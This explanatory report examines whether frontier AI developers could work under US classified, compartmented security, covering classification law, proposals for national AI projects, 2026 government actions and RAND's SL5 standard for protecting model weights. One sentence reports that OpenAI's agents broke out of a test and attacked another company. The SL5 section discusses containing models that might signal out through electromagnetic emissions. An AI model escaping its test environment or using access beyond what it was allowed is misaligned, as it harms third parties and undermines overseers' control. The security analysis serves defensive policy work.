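# Could frontier AI be developed under compartmented, classified security?

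## What would compartmented, classified security mean for an AI company?

Compartmented, classified security is the system the United States government uses to protect its military, intelligence and nuclear secrets. It combines a legal status for information (classification), vetting for people (clearance), accredited rooms and networks, and the practice of dividing secret work so that few people know the whole. The government has used it for nuclear weapons, spy satellites and stealth aircraft. Several organizations now propose something like it for frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nobody designed the system for such companies, which are private, employ many foreign nationals and sell their models to the public.

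### How the system works

The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), an executive order, governs most US government secrets. An official with written authority to classify assigns information to one of three levels, according to the harm its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and may not classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need.

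A security clearance is a government finding that a person may have access to classified information up to a stated level. It can take months to get, and as a rule only citizens can hold one. To see classified information, a cleared person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. Under the order, this means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires the specific information for a "lawful and authorized governmental function". That requirement is awkward for an AI company. A researcher who wants to read a colleague's results because they might improve next year's chatbot has a good reason to read them, but not obviously a governmental one. Engineers at a defense contractor don't have this problem, since their secret work is for the government anyway.

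A compartment formalizes need-to-know by restricting a body of secret information to named people, whatever clearance others hold. The intelligence agencies' version is called sensitive compartmented information. People may normally read or discuss it only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that the government has accredited for the purpose.

A special access program goes further, with access limits and safeguards beyond those normal for its classification level. Unless the president decides otherwise, only six senior officials, including the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, and their principal deputies can create one. They need either a statute that requires the program or a specific finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the usual access rules would not protect it. The number of people who ordinarily have access must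 be "reasonably small", which is hard to reconcile with a research staff of thousands. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) covers procedures for nominating each person for access, polygraphs, reports of private foreign travel, entry and exit inspections, and control of electronic devices.

A company, like its staff, needs a clearance to work with classified information. A facility clearance is a government finding that the company may hold such information, and it depends partly on whether foreign interests own the company, control it or can influence its decisions. A company with foreign investors can still be cleared if the government accepts arrangements that keep them away from the classified work. For the most sensitive kinds of information, the government may also want a "national interest determination", a finding that giving such a company access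 serves the country. The Department of the Air Force's *National Industrial Security Program* (2026) includes a process for these determinations, as well as sections on foreign persons serving as officers or directors and on changes of ownership after a clearance. Frontier AI developers raise money all over the world, some of it from foreign governments' investment funds, so the ownership test would matter for them.

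### Can the government classify what a company discovers on its own?

Under the 2009 order, officials cannot classify an AI company's research if the company really is working on its own account. They can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or produced it, or if someone produced it for the government. A training method that a company's staff devise with private money does not meet this condition, though AI research could meet the order's others. Scientific and technological matters relating to national security are eligible, but basic research with no clear relation to national security is not, and officials may not classify anything in order to restrain competition. The order's sanctions are similarly limited to government employees and the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. An AI company may well be a contractor for some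 purpose, but selling a chatbot to an agency hardly makes its whole research program work for that agency.

Nuclear information is different because Congress legislated for it. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 as the only American statutes, when it was written, to set up a program for restricting the spread of information. They protect Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such data "born secret". Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that other information is open until an official classifies it, whereas Restricted Data is secret from its creation, even if a student works it out alone from library books.

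The regulations make the doctrine a little less automatic for private work. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the Department of Energy to classify information that a private party generated without a government contract, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can make that decision, in writing, and the department must then announce it in the Federal Register. The department has seldom used this power. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) at first reported one case, a privately developed enrichment process, and then learned of perhaps two more from the recollections of the then-head and a former head of the department's classification office.

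Zhang and Henderson think a model itself could be Restricted Data. If training has encoded nuclear weapons information in a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it run) and the public can retrieve that information, then the weights, or the part of them that carries it, might be secret from that moment. If the company keeps the weights to itself and can filter what the model produces, perhaps only the outputs would be secret. Their main precedent is *United States v. The Progressive*. In 1979 the magazine planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how to build a hydrogen bomb, which he had put together from interviews and public sources. The government argued that the danger lay in combining concepts that nobody had disclosed together before, and a federal court granted a preliminary injunction. That argument is relevant to language models because people use them largely to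 combine scattered public facts.

The precedent is weaker than it looks, though. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, note that the government dropped the case before an appeals court could review the injunction, and that American law has a strong presumption against prior restraint, meaning orders that stop speech before it happens. They also doubt that the government could easily show in advance that a developer had "reason to believe" its model would harm the country, which the offense requires. They think officials are somewhat unlikely to build a licensing scheme for AI on the Act without new legislation. Even if the government won in court, the ruling would cover only what a model can reveal about nuclear matters. Training methods are mostly mathematics and engineering, and the nuclear regulations presume that basic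 science in both fields is unclassified.

Outside the nuclear field, the government has several partial tools. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* explains that the Commissioner of Patents can keep a patent application secret and withhold the patent for as long as a secrecy order lasts. UpCounsel, a legal services company, notes that such an order differs from classification because it restricts the application. The Commissioner therefore has nothing to restrict if a developer treats its methods as trade secrets and never files an application. Export controls can require a license to send certain software or technical data abroad, which limits who may receive it but doesn't make it secret at home.

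The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, gives the president broad authority to direct private industry for national defense. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, observed that Congress designed the Act's core powers for steel mills and tank factories, and that they are an awkward fit for a dispute about AI. It also reported that the latest extension ran through September 2026, so any later use depends on renewal. If the president used the Act to take charge of part of a company's research, the results might be "under the control" of the government, and so open to classification under the 2009 order. That is arguable either way, and it would be unwise to plan a national program around the answer.

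That leaves two dependable routes. A company can sign a contract to do secret work, in which case the results count as work for the government, or Congress can pass an AI counterpart to the Atomic Energy Act. A contract needs the company's consent, and a statute would have to survive the First Amendment. The contract route also causes delays. When a contractor's employee develops something new that she thinks needs classification, she has to protect it as though it were classified and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. That delay may be tolerable for an aircraft part, but in a company where researchers start new experiments every day based on the previous day's results, it would probably force the government to write very broad rules in advance about what is secret.

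### What there is to protect

An AI company's most compact secret is its model weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware without the company's permission. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that make training work, are much harder to delimit. Some are in code and documents, but others are in people's heads, including the knowledge of which promising ideas failed, which can save a competitor months. A thief who takes weights gets one model that will become outdated, while one who takes the methods can also train the next model, given enough computing power. An employee who leaves for a competitor takes a good deal of this knowledge along without stealing anything.

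Much of the training data is public text. The data's value lies in how the company selected and cleaned it, in examples that the company paid experts to write, and in material that earlier models generated. Under the 2009 order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the whole reveals something that the items don't, though the ownership condition still applies. Unreleased models are also sensitive, because they may be more capable than anything on the market and may not yet have their safeguards. So are the company's plans for what it will train, when and where, and knowledge of what an unreleased model can do. According to Lawfare, developers understand their models' abilities weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse can prepare, and this gap is widening.

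### One model, from idea to customer

Imagine an ordinary case in which a researcher suspects that changing how a model handles long documents would make it cheaper to train. She discusses the idea at lunch, writes it up on an internal message board, and tests it on a series of small models. At this point there are no weights worth stealing, and the secret may be two sentences long. Her team and anyone else who reads the board can learn it, which could mean hundreds of people in a company with an open research culture.

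The idea works, and the company adopts it for its next large model. Data teams assemble the training text, partly from outside suppliers. Engineers write the code that spreads the work over many thousands of chips, and the main training run starts. The run lasts weeks or months. Engineers on duty restart it after hardware faults and save checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights at that point. The machines may belong to a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that runs very large cloud data centers. In that case, the hyperscaler's technicians replace failed parts, and equipment makers supply the low-level software that the machines run on. These outsiders have no reason to read the weights, but they work on or near the machines that hold them.

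Next the developer trains the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Paid raters, often at other firms, compare its answers. Several teams work on the model at once, using their own copies or sharing one, so more people have access to the weights just as the model becomes useful.

Testing also brings in the company's safety staff, outside specialists who try to break the safeguards, and now the government. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2, 2026, provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on their ability in cyber operations. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory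 licensing. But its benchmarking process is classified, so an official may hold a classified assessment of an unclassified commercial model.

When the company releases a model, it copies the weights to servers in many data centers, some perhaps in other companies' clouds or in other countries. Operations staff keep the service running and watch for abuse. Customers, who number in the hundreds of millions for the largest products, never receive the weights, but they can question the model as long as they like and learn something about it from its answers.

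A compartment would therefore have to work differently for ideas than for finished weights. It would have to limit what colleagues tell each other about an idea. For the weights, it would have to control the machines, the copies and the technicians who maintain the machines, while still letting the public use the model.

### Securing, classifying and owning

Much of the debate conflates three aims that can each be pursued without the others: securing the weights against foreign states, classifying the research, and putting the work under government ownership or direction.

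A private company can secure its model weights with its own money and without security clearances. Security Level 5, the top level in a scheme from the research organization RAND, is a standard of this kind, meant to withstand the most capable states. In principle, a company could meet it and still publish all its training methods. The reverse is already common, with several developers letting anyone download their weights while keeping their data and methods secret. This secrecy is commercial and involves no legal classification, but it shows that protecting research and protecting weights are separate tasks.

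Classification also doesn't require government ownership. The private enrichment process is one example, and shareholder-owned defense companies have built secret aircraft for decades. The federal government also owns facilities that work openly, such as Fermilab in Illinois, which publishes its particle physics research.

The government can also try to direct a company that it doesn't own and whose work it hasn't classified. In February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic give up limits it had set on the use of its Claude models. If he had carried out the threat and won, the Pentagon would have controlled an important decision about a commercial product without buying any of the company or classifying any of its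 work. Commentators often call such cases "nationalization", but The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* rightly objects that the word can obscure as much as it clarifies.

Protecting a model's weights and protecting the methods behind it require different security measures. If the only concern is that a foreign intelligence service will copy the weights, the company has to change how it runs its machines and monitor the people who can reach them, but it has no evident reason to make every theorist get a security clearance. Even perfect server security does little to keep methods from spreading, so a company worried about that has to restrict what researchers may tell one another.

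## Who wants state-level protection for AI research, and what do they ask for?

People who want state-level protection for AI disagree about what the state should protect. A few expect or want a national AI project, while others would leave the work in private companies and have the government help defend it. Most of the proposals date from 2024 and 2025. The government became much more active in 2026, though largely on a different problem from the one the proposals addressed.

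### Calls for a national project

The idea of a government AI project reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had recently fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing its security. He argued, as *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) summarizes it, that AI far beyond human ability might well arrive before 2030, and that AI would increasingly do AI research itself, speeding up progress further. At some point a shocking demonstration or a serious attack would alarm the national security agencies. The president would then consider ideas that seemed outrageous in 2024, from locking down the companies to nationalizing the research. This was more a forecast than a plan, and it covers very different outcomes.

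In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, this was the top recommendation of the 32 in the Commission's annual report.

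Two provisions partly defined the phrase. Congress would give the executive branch broad, multiyear authority to sign contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The Pentagon would give AI development a DX rating, the top priority in the system that ranks defense orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before lower-rated and ordinary commercial ones, so the project could get scarce equipment sooner. These provisions would help fund and speed up the work, but they wouldn't make any of it secret.

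The commissioners later described a much more modest project than the name suggests. When Axios asked Commissioner Michael Kuiken what it would involve, he said it had to be "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. He described the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project as contracts with industry too. He worried most about surprise, and thought the United States should assume that China might be further ahead than American intelligence knew. Such contracts could lead to classified research, but only if officials wrote secrecy into them.

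Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security, are far more concerned with spies. They spent 12 months studying how a national project could work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, data center builders and constitutional lawyers. They believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier AI developer in the United States. If so, the country has no lead to protect, and faster American research mostly helps China.

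Harris and Harris describe one way the race might end: an American company gets noticeably close to superintelligence, and China copies what it needs, quietly sabotages the company's further work, and hands the stolen technology to its own developers to finish. To prevent this, they want a new data center, possibly of gigawatt scale, designed for security from the start. They also want counterintelligence operations that disrupt rival projects, and a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no one person or group can use the technology unchecked. They consider it a difficult question whether the government should nationalize the companies or hire them, and they recommend some measures it could take even without a full project.

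Much of their evidence is impossible for outsiders to check because they rely heavily on unnamed insiders and have redacted parts of the text. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. The public cases they cite are better documented: a Chinese hacking group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets, and state-backed hackers got a key to sensitive Microsoft cloud data. These cases make it plausible that China could steal a frontier model's weights, but none involved such a theft.

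A former OpenAI researcher gave Harris and Harris a different explanation for weak security. He guessed that the company's leaders knew about the danger and didn't care, because the government would punish them lightly at most, whereas falling behind would mean losing the race. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. If he is right, warning the companies won't achieve much, and the government will have to pay or compel them to improve security.

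### Better defenses for private companies

Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's security levels, also thinks the market won't solve the problem. He points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a breach. If a foreign government plants a hidden way into a model for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. A company also puts itself at a disadvantage if it spends heavily on security while its competitors don't.

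Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year government program to develop the tools for RAND's Security Level 5 (SL5). He wants them ready in case a model turns out to be important enough to need them, but doesn't ask anyone to use all of them immediately. Agencies would pay for research on safer hardware, stage quarterly attacks on important AI systems to test their defenses, and help companies find flaws in their software.

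The most expensive part is a set of secure data centers. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would start with small prototypes that could run finished models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these could also house a model whose importance became clear only after training. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites and run them through partnerships, much as it runs the national laboratories, but it would not necessarily own the models or the companies. Only vetted people who were needed at a site could enter.

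Nevo also wants the government to develop ways to screen AI staff who have access to sensitive systems, which might require changes to employment law. He wants key people in the industry to get security clearances faster so that intelligence agencies can tell them about threats. People with these clearances could still work on entirely unclassified research.

He argues that having the option of SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI down. That is fair, but most of the inconvenience comes when a company uses the tools, so his plan postpones it. The emergency shelter also can't do much for a model that someone has already copied, and a company may not know whether that has happened.

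The proposal closest to full classification comes from Arnold (2025), a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* responds to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had proposed that the law make developers disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold agreed with disclosure but thought it would do nothing to stop spies. He wanted stricter rules for more dangerous models. Developers of low-risk models would have almost no obligations. Intermediate models would face a mix of mandatory transparency and state-enforced secrecy for assets such as weights and novel algorithms.

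For high-risk models, he proposed government-audited data centers, federal vetting and clearance for staff, and a new classification system that would treat the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. He thought this might make a full Manhattan-style program unnecessary. Government money would help pay for the security, giving companies some reason to accept it.

Arnold's plan would probably need a new statute, and its secrecy could come too late. His thresholds depend on abilities such as strategic planning and autonomous decision-making, which a developer often can't measure until it has trained the model. By then, many staff may already know the methods that Arnold would make secret. Officials could classify research earlier, based on what they expected a model to do, but they would then restrict much harmless research too.

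Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of U.S. AI companies as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to the companies as a business decision. Their article, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, appeared in the law and policy journal Just Security on November 30, 2026.

Other proposals before Congress are more modest than the Commission's. Arnold supports the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan bill under which the National Security Agency's AI Security Center would write a playbook on threats to sensitive AI systems and how to counter them. The bill would give companies better advice, but it wouldn't create a government project. After the Democrats won large majorities in the November 2026 elections, Wiblin suggested in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress could make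 companies fix the security of their model weights before they train more powerful models. He thinks both parties could support such a law. The president could still veto it, and Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him.

### What the government has done

The government has so far added more secrecy to its own dealings with AI companies than to the companies' research. One example is the classified benchmarking under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reported that the order's voluntary period of early government access had fallen from 90 days to 30, and that the White House issued a separate national security memorandum on AI the same week. The companies were already limiting some models to approved partners because those models could be dangerous if misused.

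It is debatable how voluntary this is. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that the US government caused two of America's most capable models to be unavailable worldwide for 18 days that June. In August the administration refused to publish its framework for access to frontier models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. As of October 13 the framework was not public, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, also reported that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

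The White House accord of September 2026 deals with another danger. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. They met officials again on December 3, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they agreed on. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

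The controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That goal is sensible after a year in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, but Arnold and the Harrises worry mainly about what outsiders might do to the model. Some defenses, such as limits on the network connections around a model, address both dangers. But an auditor could find that a company had met every published commitment without learning whether a foreign spy worked there.

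Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, named after his own term for AI, in October 2026. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists senior officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office as the other members. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15, which gave it until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. The force agreed to commission a report on AI's risks, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks. A White House account of the meeting did not mention any discussion of new laws or rules.

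The force may even move some responsibility back to industry, because Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it will coordinate enforcement against foreign states, criminals and others who misuse AI. Prosecuting thieves may deter some people, but prosecutors can do little about a spy who has already taken a copy of the weights to Beijing.

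Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that officials often partly reverse moves like these, but some of the change usually remains, and information and power become more concentrated each time. He believes that the security risks are real and that governments will inevitably lock down frontier AI, much as they took control of tanks and missiles. He fears the technology will end up with intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees, so he wants security measures that also distribute some of the power.

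### How rivals might react

A national project might also provoke the attacks it was supposed to withstand, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They reason that a government that sees its rival approaching a monopoly on superintelligence would sabotage the rival's project, because afterwards it may be too weak to respond. It would perhaps hack the project's training runs and, in the extreme case, bomb its data centers. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", modeled on nuclear deterrence. The Digital Speaker's *AI's Manhattan Project?*, a blog post on the paper, warns that rivals such as China would strike first.

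The argument is strongest against the kind of project Harris and Harris describe, because they want it to disrupt rival projects from the start. It is weaker against Nevo's data centers, which are meant to stop theft and tampering, although China might find it hard to tell from outside what was running in them. Hendrycks and his coauthors themselves favor protecting weights from theft.

Leaving the work to private companies wouldn't remove the danger, either. If Beijing came to believe that superintelligence would leave it defenseless, it would have much the same reason to sabotage OpenAI as to sabotage the Department of Energy. But a public American program with the stated goal of winning would give Beijing more reason to believe that, and so would calling it a "Manhattan Project."

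### Is the Manhattan Project a good model?

The name also suggests how the work would be organized. Poneman (2024), a former deputy secretary of energy, notes in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that AI's main actors, intellectual property and investment are in the private sector, unlike those of the wartime project. Poneman doubts that governments can still monopolize control over AI's development. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* adds that the government started the bomb project, oversaw all of it and understood the science. Officials today often learn what a model can do from the company that made it.

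The bomb project also used private contractors, as Kuiken could point out, but the government owned what they built. A commentary in the South China Morning Post made this point about the Genesis Mission, the administration's program to combine the Energy Department's resources with those of technology companies. It described the government as reduced from an owner to a "mere tenant". A government that hires a company to build a government factory can set the security rules before construction starts. If it buys services from a company that already has its own buildings, foreign staff and customers, it has to negotiate over each of these.

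AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points to a more basic difference between nuclear weapons and AI. A country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas AI's strategic value increases by degrees and companies profit from making their models widely available. If that continues, even perfect secrecy would give the United States a lead of some months, which it would have to keep renewing. Aschenbrenner and the Harrises expect AI to be more like the bomb, because they think the first country with superintelligence could gain a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. Much of the disagreement over how much secrecy is justified is about whether AI will provide such an advantage, and evidence from past models can't settle that.

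In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds the nuclear comparison useful in one respect, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. But unlike a bomb, which kills directly, a released model does its damage later, when people misuse it, and nuclear weapons are not released to the general public. Guards and compartments can do little about a danger that begins when a company sells its model.

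Other critics worry about how the analogy affects people's judgment. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks historical comparisons tend to console people. They know the nuclear arms race didn't end in catastrophe, so the comparison suggests that the AI race won't either. Common Dreams published a moral objection that wartime secrecy suppressed the dissent of atomic scientists, and that work continued after the threat of a German bomb had largely gone. A secret AI project could outlast its justification in the same way, because the people best placed to notice would not be free to say so in public.

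The proposals differ in what they would have the government own and in whom it would have to clear.

| Proposal | Main aim | Who would own the work | Who would need clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's forecast (2024) | Anything from securing the companies to government ownership | The companies or the government | Depends on how far the government goes |
| US-China Commission (2024) | Government direction, through contracts and priority orders | The companies, on Kuiken's account | Only people on contracts that involve secret work |
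| Harris and Harris (2025) | Securing the work and putting it under national direction | A choice between nationalization and contracts | Probably the project's researchers, since the authors treat insiders as a major threat |
| Nevo | Securing weights and other sensitive assets | The companies, with the most secure data centers in government ownership | Key industry staff, to receive threat intelligence; others would go through screening |
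| Arnold (2025) | Securing and classifying high-risk models and methods | The companies, with government money for security | Staff who work on high-risk models |
| Law on weight security, as Wiblin suggests | Securing weights | The companies | Nobody, unless the security standard required it |

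## What would RAND's top security level require?

Nevo's proposal aims for the highest of the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), on which Nevo was first author. The levels cover only the theft of weights. Weights are easier to guard than methods, partly because most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights directly. Many more employees need to know the model's architecture, meaning the structure that the weights fill, and it is small enough for an engineer to remember.

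### Attackers and levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff members of frontier AI developers and six government specialists in information security. With their help, it listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways to gain access to the weights, in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords. Others include reading the radio signals that computers give off, tampering with equipment before delivery, extorting an employee, and seizing the building with soldiers. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. Some are also cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, for example, costs $180.

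The report sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states, and estimates how likely each class is to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic security. By its estimates, an amateur, a professional hacker and a criminal syndicate each have at most a 20 percent chance of getting an accomplice hired. A leading intelligence agency on a routine operation has a 40 to 60 percent chance, and a top state that makes the target a priority has more than 80 percent. Bribery is easier, and even the syndicate has a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding with it.

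These figures are rough averages of the experts' opinions, which differed most about the strongest attackers. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of such operations they know about never become public, so counting only publicly known attacks will underestimate the danger.

Each of the five security levels corresponds to a class of attacker, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it.

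| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled insiders | Interfaces that stop authorized users from copying the weights, two independent layers of defense |
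| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, about 100 security staff, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

An independent layer is one that the security team expects to hold even if all the others fail. A company needs several because a strong state will probably have some "zero-days", software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about. A single zero-day might defeat one layer, or two if they share software.

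Working under SL5 would be strange for people used to a technology company. Armed guards would protect the machines, and nobody, however senior, could work on the system alone. Inspectors would check the isolated equipment about once a week for drill holes and swapped cables. If someone lost an encryption key, the data it protected could not be recovered. Engineers couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault, because security would take priority over keeping the system running.

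For models in everyday use, RAND suggested sealed hardware that would hold the weights and answer questions but could never output the weights. It knew of no existing version. In 2024, it concluded that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and that a company would likely need help from the national security community to put all the measures in place. The details of the benchmark suggest that companies would want security agencies to recommend trustworthy suppliers, advise on tamperproof enclosures and provide counterintelligence support.

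Some of the experts doubted that the extra levels were worth having, either because they thought SL3 would stop every attacker or because they thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. Nobody can settle this by testing, since the relevant attackers don't take part in tests. SL5 is therefore an informed guess about what would be enough, and it is cautiously defined as a system that one could *plausibly* claim would thwart most such operations.

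### What the draft standard would have a company build

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into something a company could build. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, though not as endorsers. The group also plans a concrete roadmap for reaching equivalent security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

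Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. Besides the weights, their list of critical assets includes research and software that could help an adversary build a similar model, the data that goes into a model, and outputs that someone could use to imitate it. They also want to prevent sabotage. The draft covers only what a company must start years ahead, such as buildings and chips, so that it could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of deciding to.

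The design is mainly meant for a company whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. It assumes that such a company would earn more from using its models internally than from selling access to them. This makes the design much easier, because the SL5 network then has no public-facing parts. A company that still depends on selling the same model to the public would have to work out separately how to serve it securely.

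The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It can link several buildings, including offices far from the data center. Each link between buildings needs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the traffic. All systems with direct access to protected weights run in weight enclaves, the most isolated part of the network. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

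Only approved code can run in an enclave, and a cryptographic signature must show that it is the code that passed testing. Researchers can't experiment interactively there, as many of them normally do. They and AI models can experiment more freely elsewhere in the SL5 network, where the models' experiments run in confined environments. But training, fine-tuning and research on a model's inner workings need direct access to weights, so they have to take place inside an enclave. RAND had already noted that much popular software for debugging and studying models fails even the SL3 rules, because it gives the user full access to the weights. Getting ordinary research software across the air gap is also a problem.

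**Buildings.** Every machine and desk with access to the SL5 network must be in a "Red Zone" built to an applicable part of the SCIF rules. Thiergart and colleagues ban all wireless devices and allow windows only where safety codes require them. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from slipping in behind an authorized person. Radio shielding surrounds the zone, and the racks that process protected models need additional shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. The additional shielding would hinder both spies outside and a model that tried to send messages by varying the machine's electromagnetic emissions. These rules would be harder to meet across the largest data centers than in one secure room.

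**Chips.** An AI accelerator, the specialized chip that trains and runs models, normally sits in a host computer that can read much of what the chip does. Under the draft, the weights would reach the accelerator encrypted, and the accelerator would block the host's access to the chip's memory before decrypting them. The accelerator would also encrypt what it sends to other chips, resist physical tampering and run only signed code.

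Signatures alone aren't enough, because an attacker who controls the host might run permitted operations in an order that leaks the weights piece by piece. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip enforce an approved sequence, or combining many small operations into larger ones that someone has checked for leaks.

Commercial chips don't yet meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a protected area in the host's processor, and commercial chipmakers don't design their protections to withstand physical attack. A developer can't fix this with its own software, so it has to persuade the manufacturer to change the chip during the design phase, years before delivery. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable chips will be ready in time.

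**People.** The draft divides jobs into five sensitivity levels. Every employee fills in a private version of the government's security clearance form, and the company also interviews employees at the top two levels and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employees have to report foreign contacts at the third level and travel at the fourth, and at the fifth they accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Critical operations on weights need approval from two people, at least one at the top level.

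This grading may conflict with the rules for buildings. Every access point to the SL5 network is in a Red Zone, where two authorized people must be present at all times and which only people at the top level may enter unescorted. A researcher who used the network daily would therefore need either the top level, which the draft describes as a role for the custodians of weights, or a custodian as an escort all day. A company with a thousand such researchers would have to appoint a great many custodians or have its custodians spend much of their time as escorts. Thiergart and colleagues may well change this in a later version, but the current draft seems to require top-level vetting of far more people than the five levels suggest.

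A company would keep a list of its suppliers, pass its security requirements down to their subcontractors, and test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Inspectors would look for counterfeit or altered parts, using X-rays if necessary.

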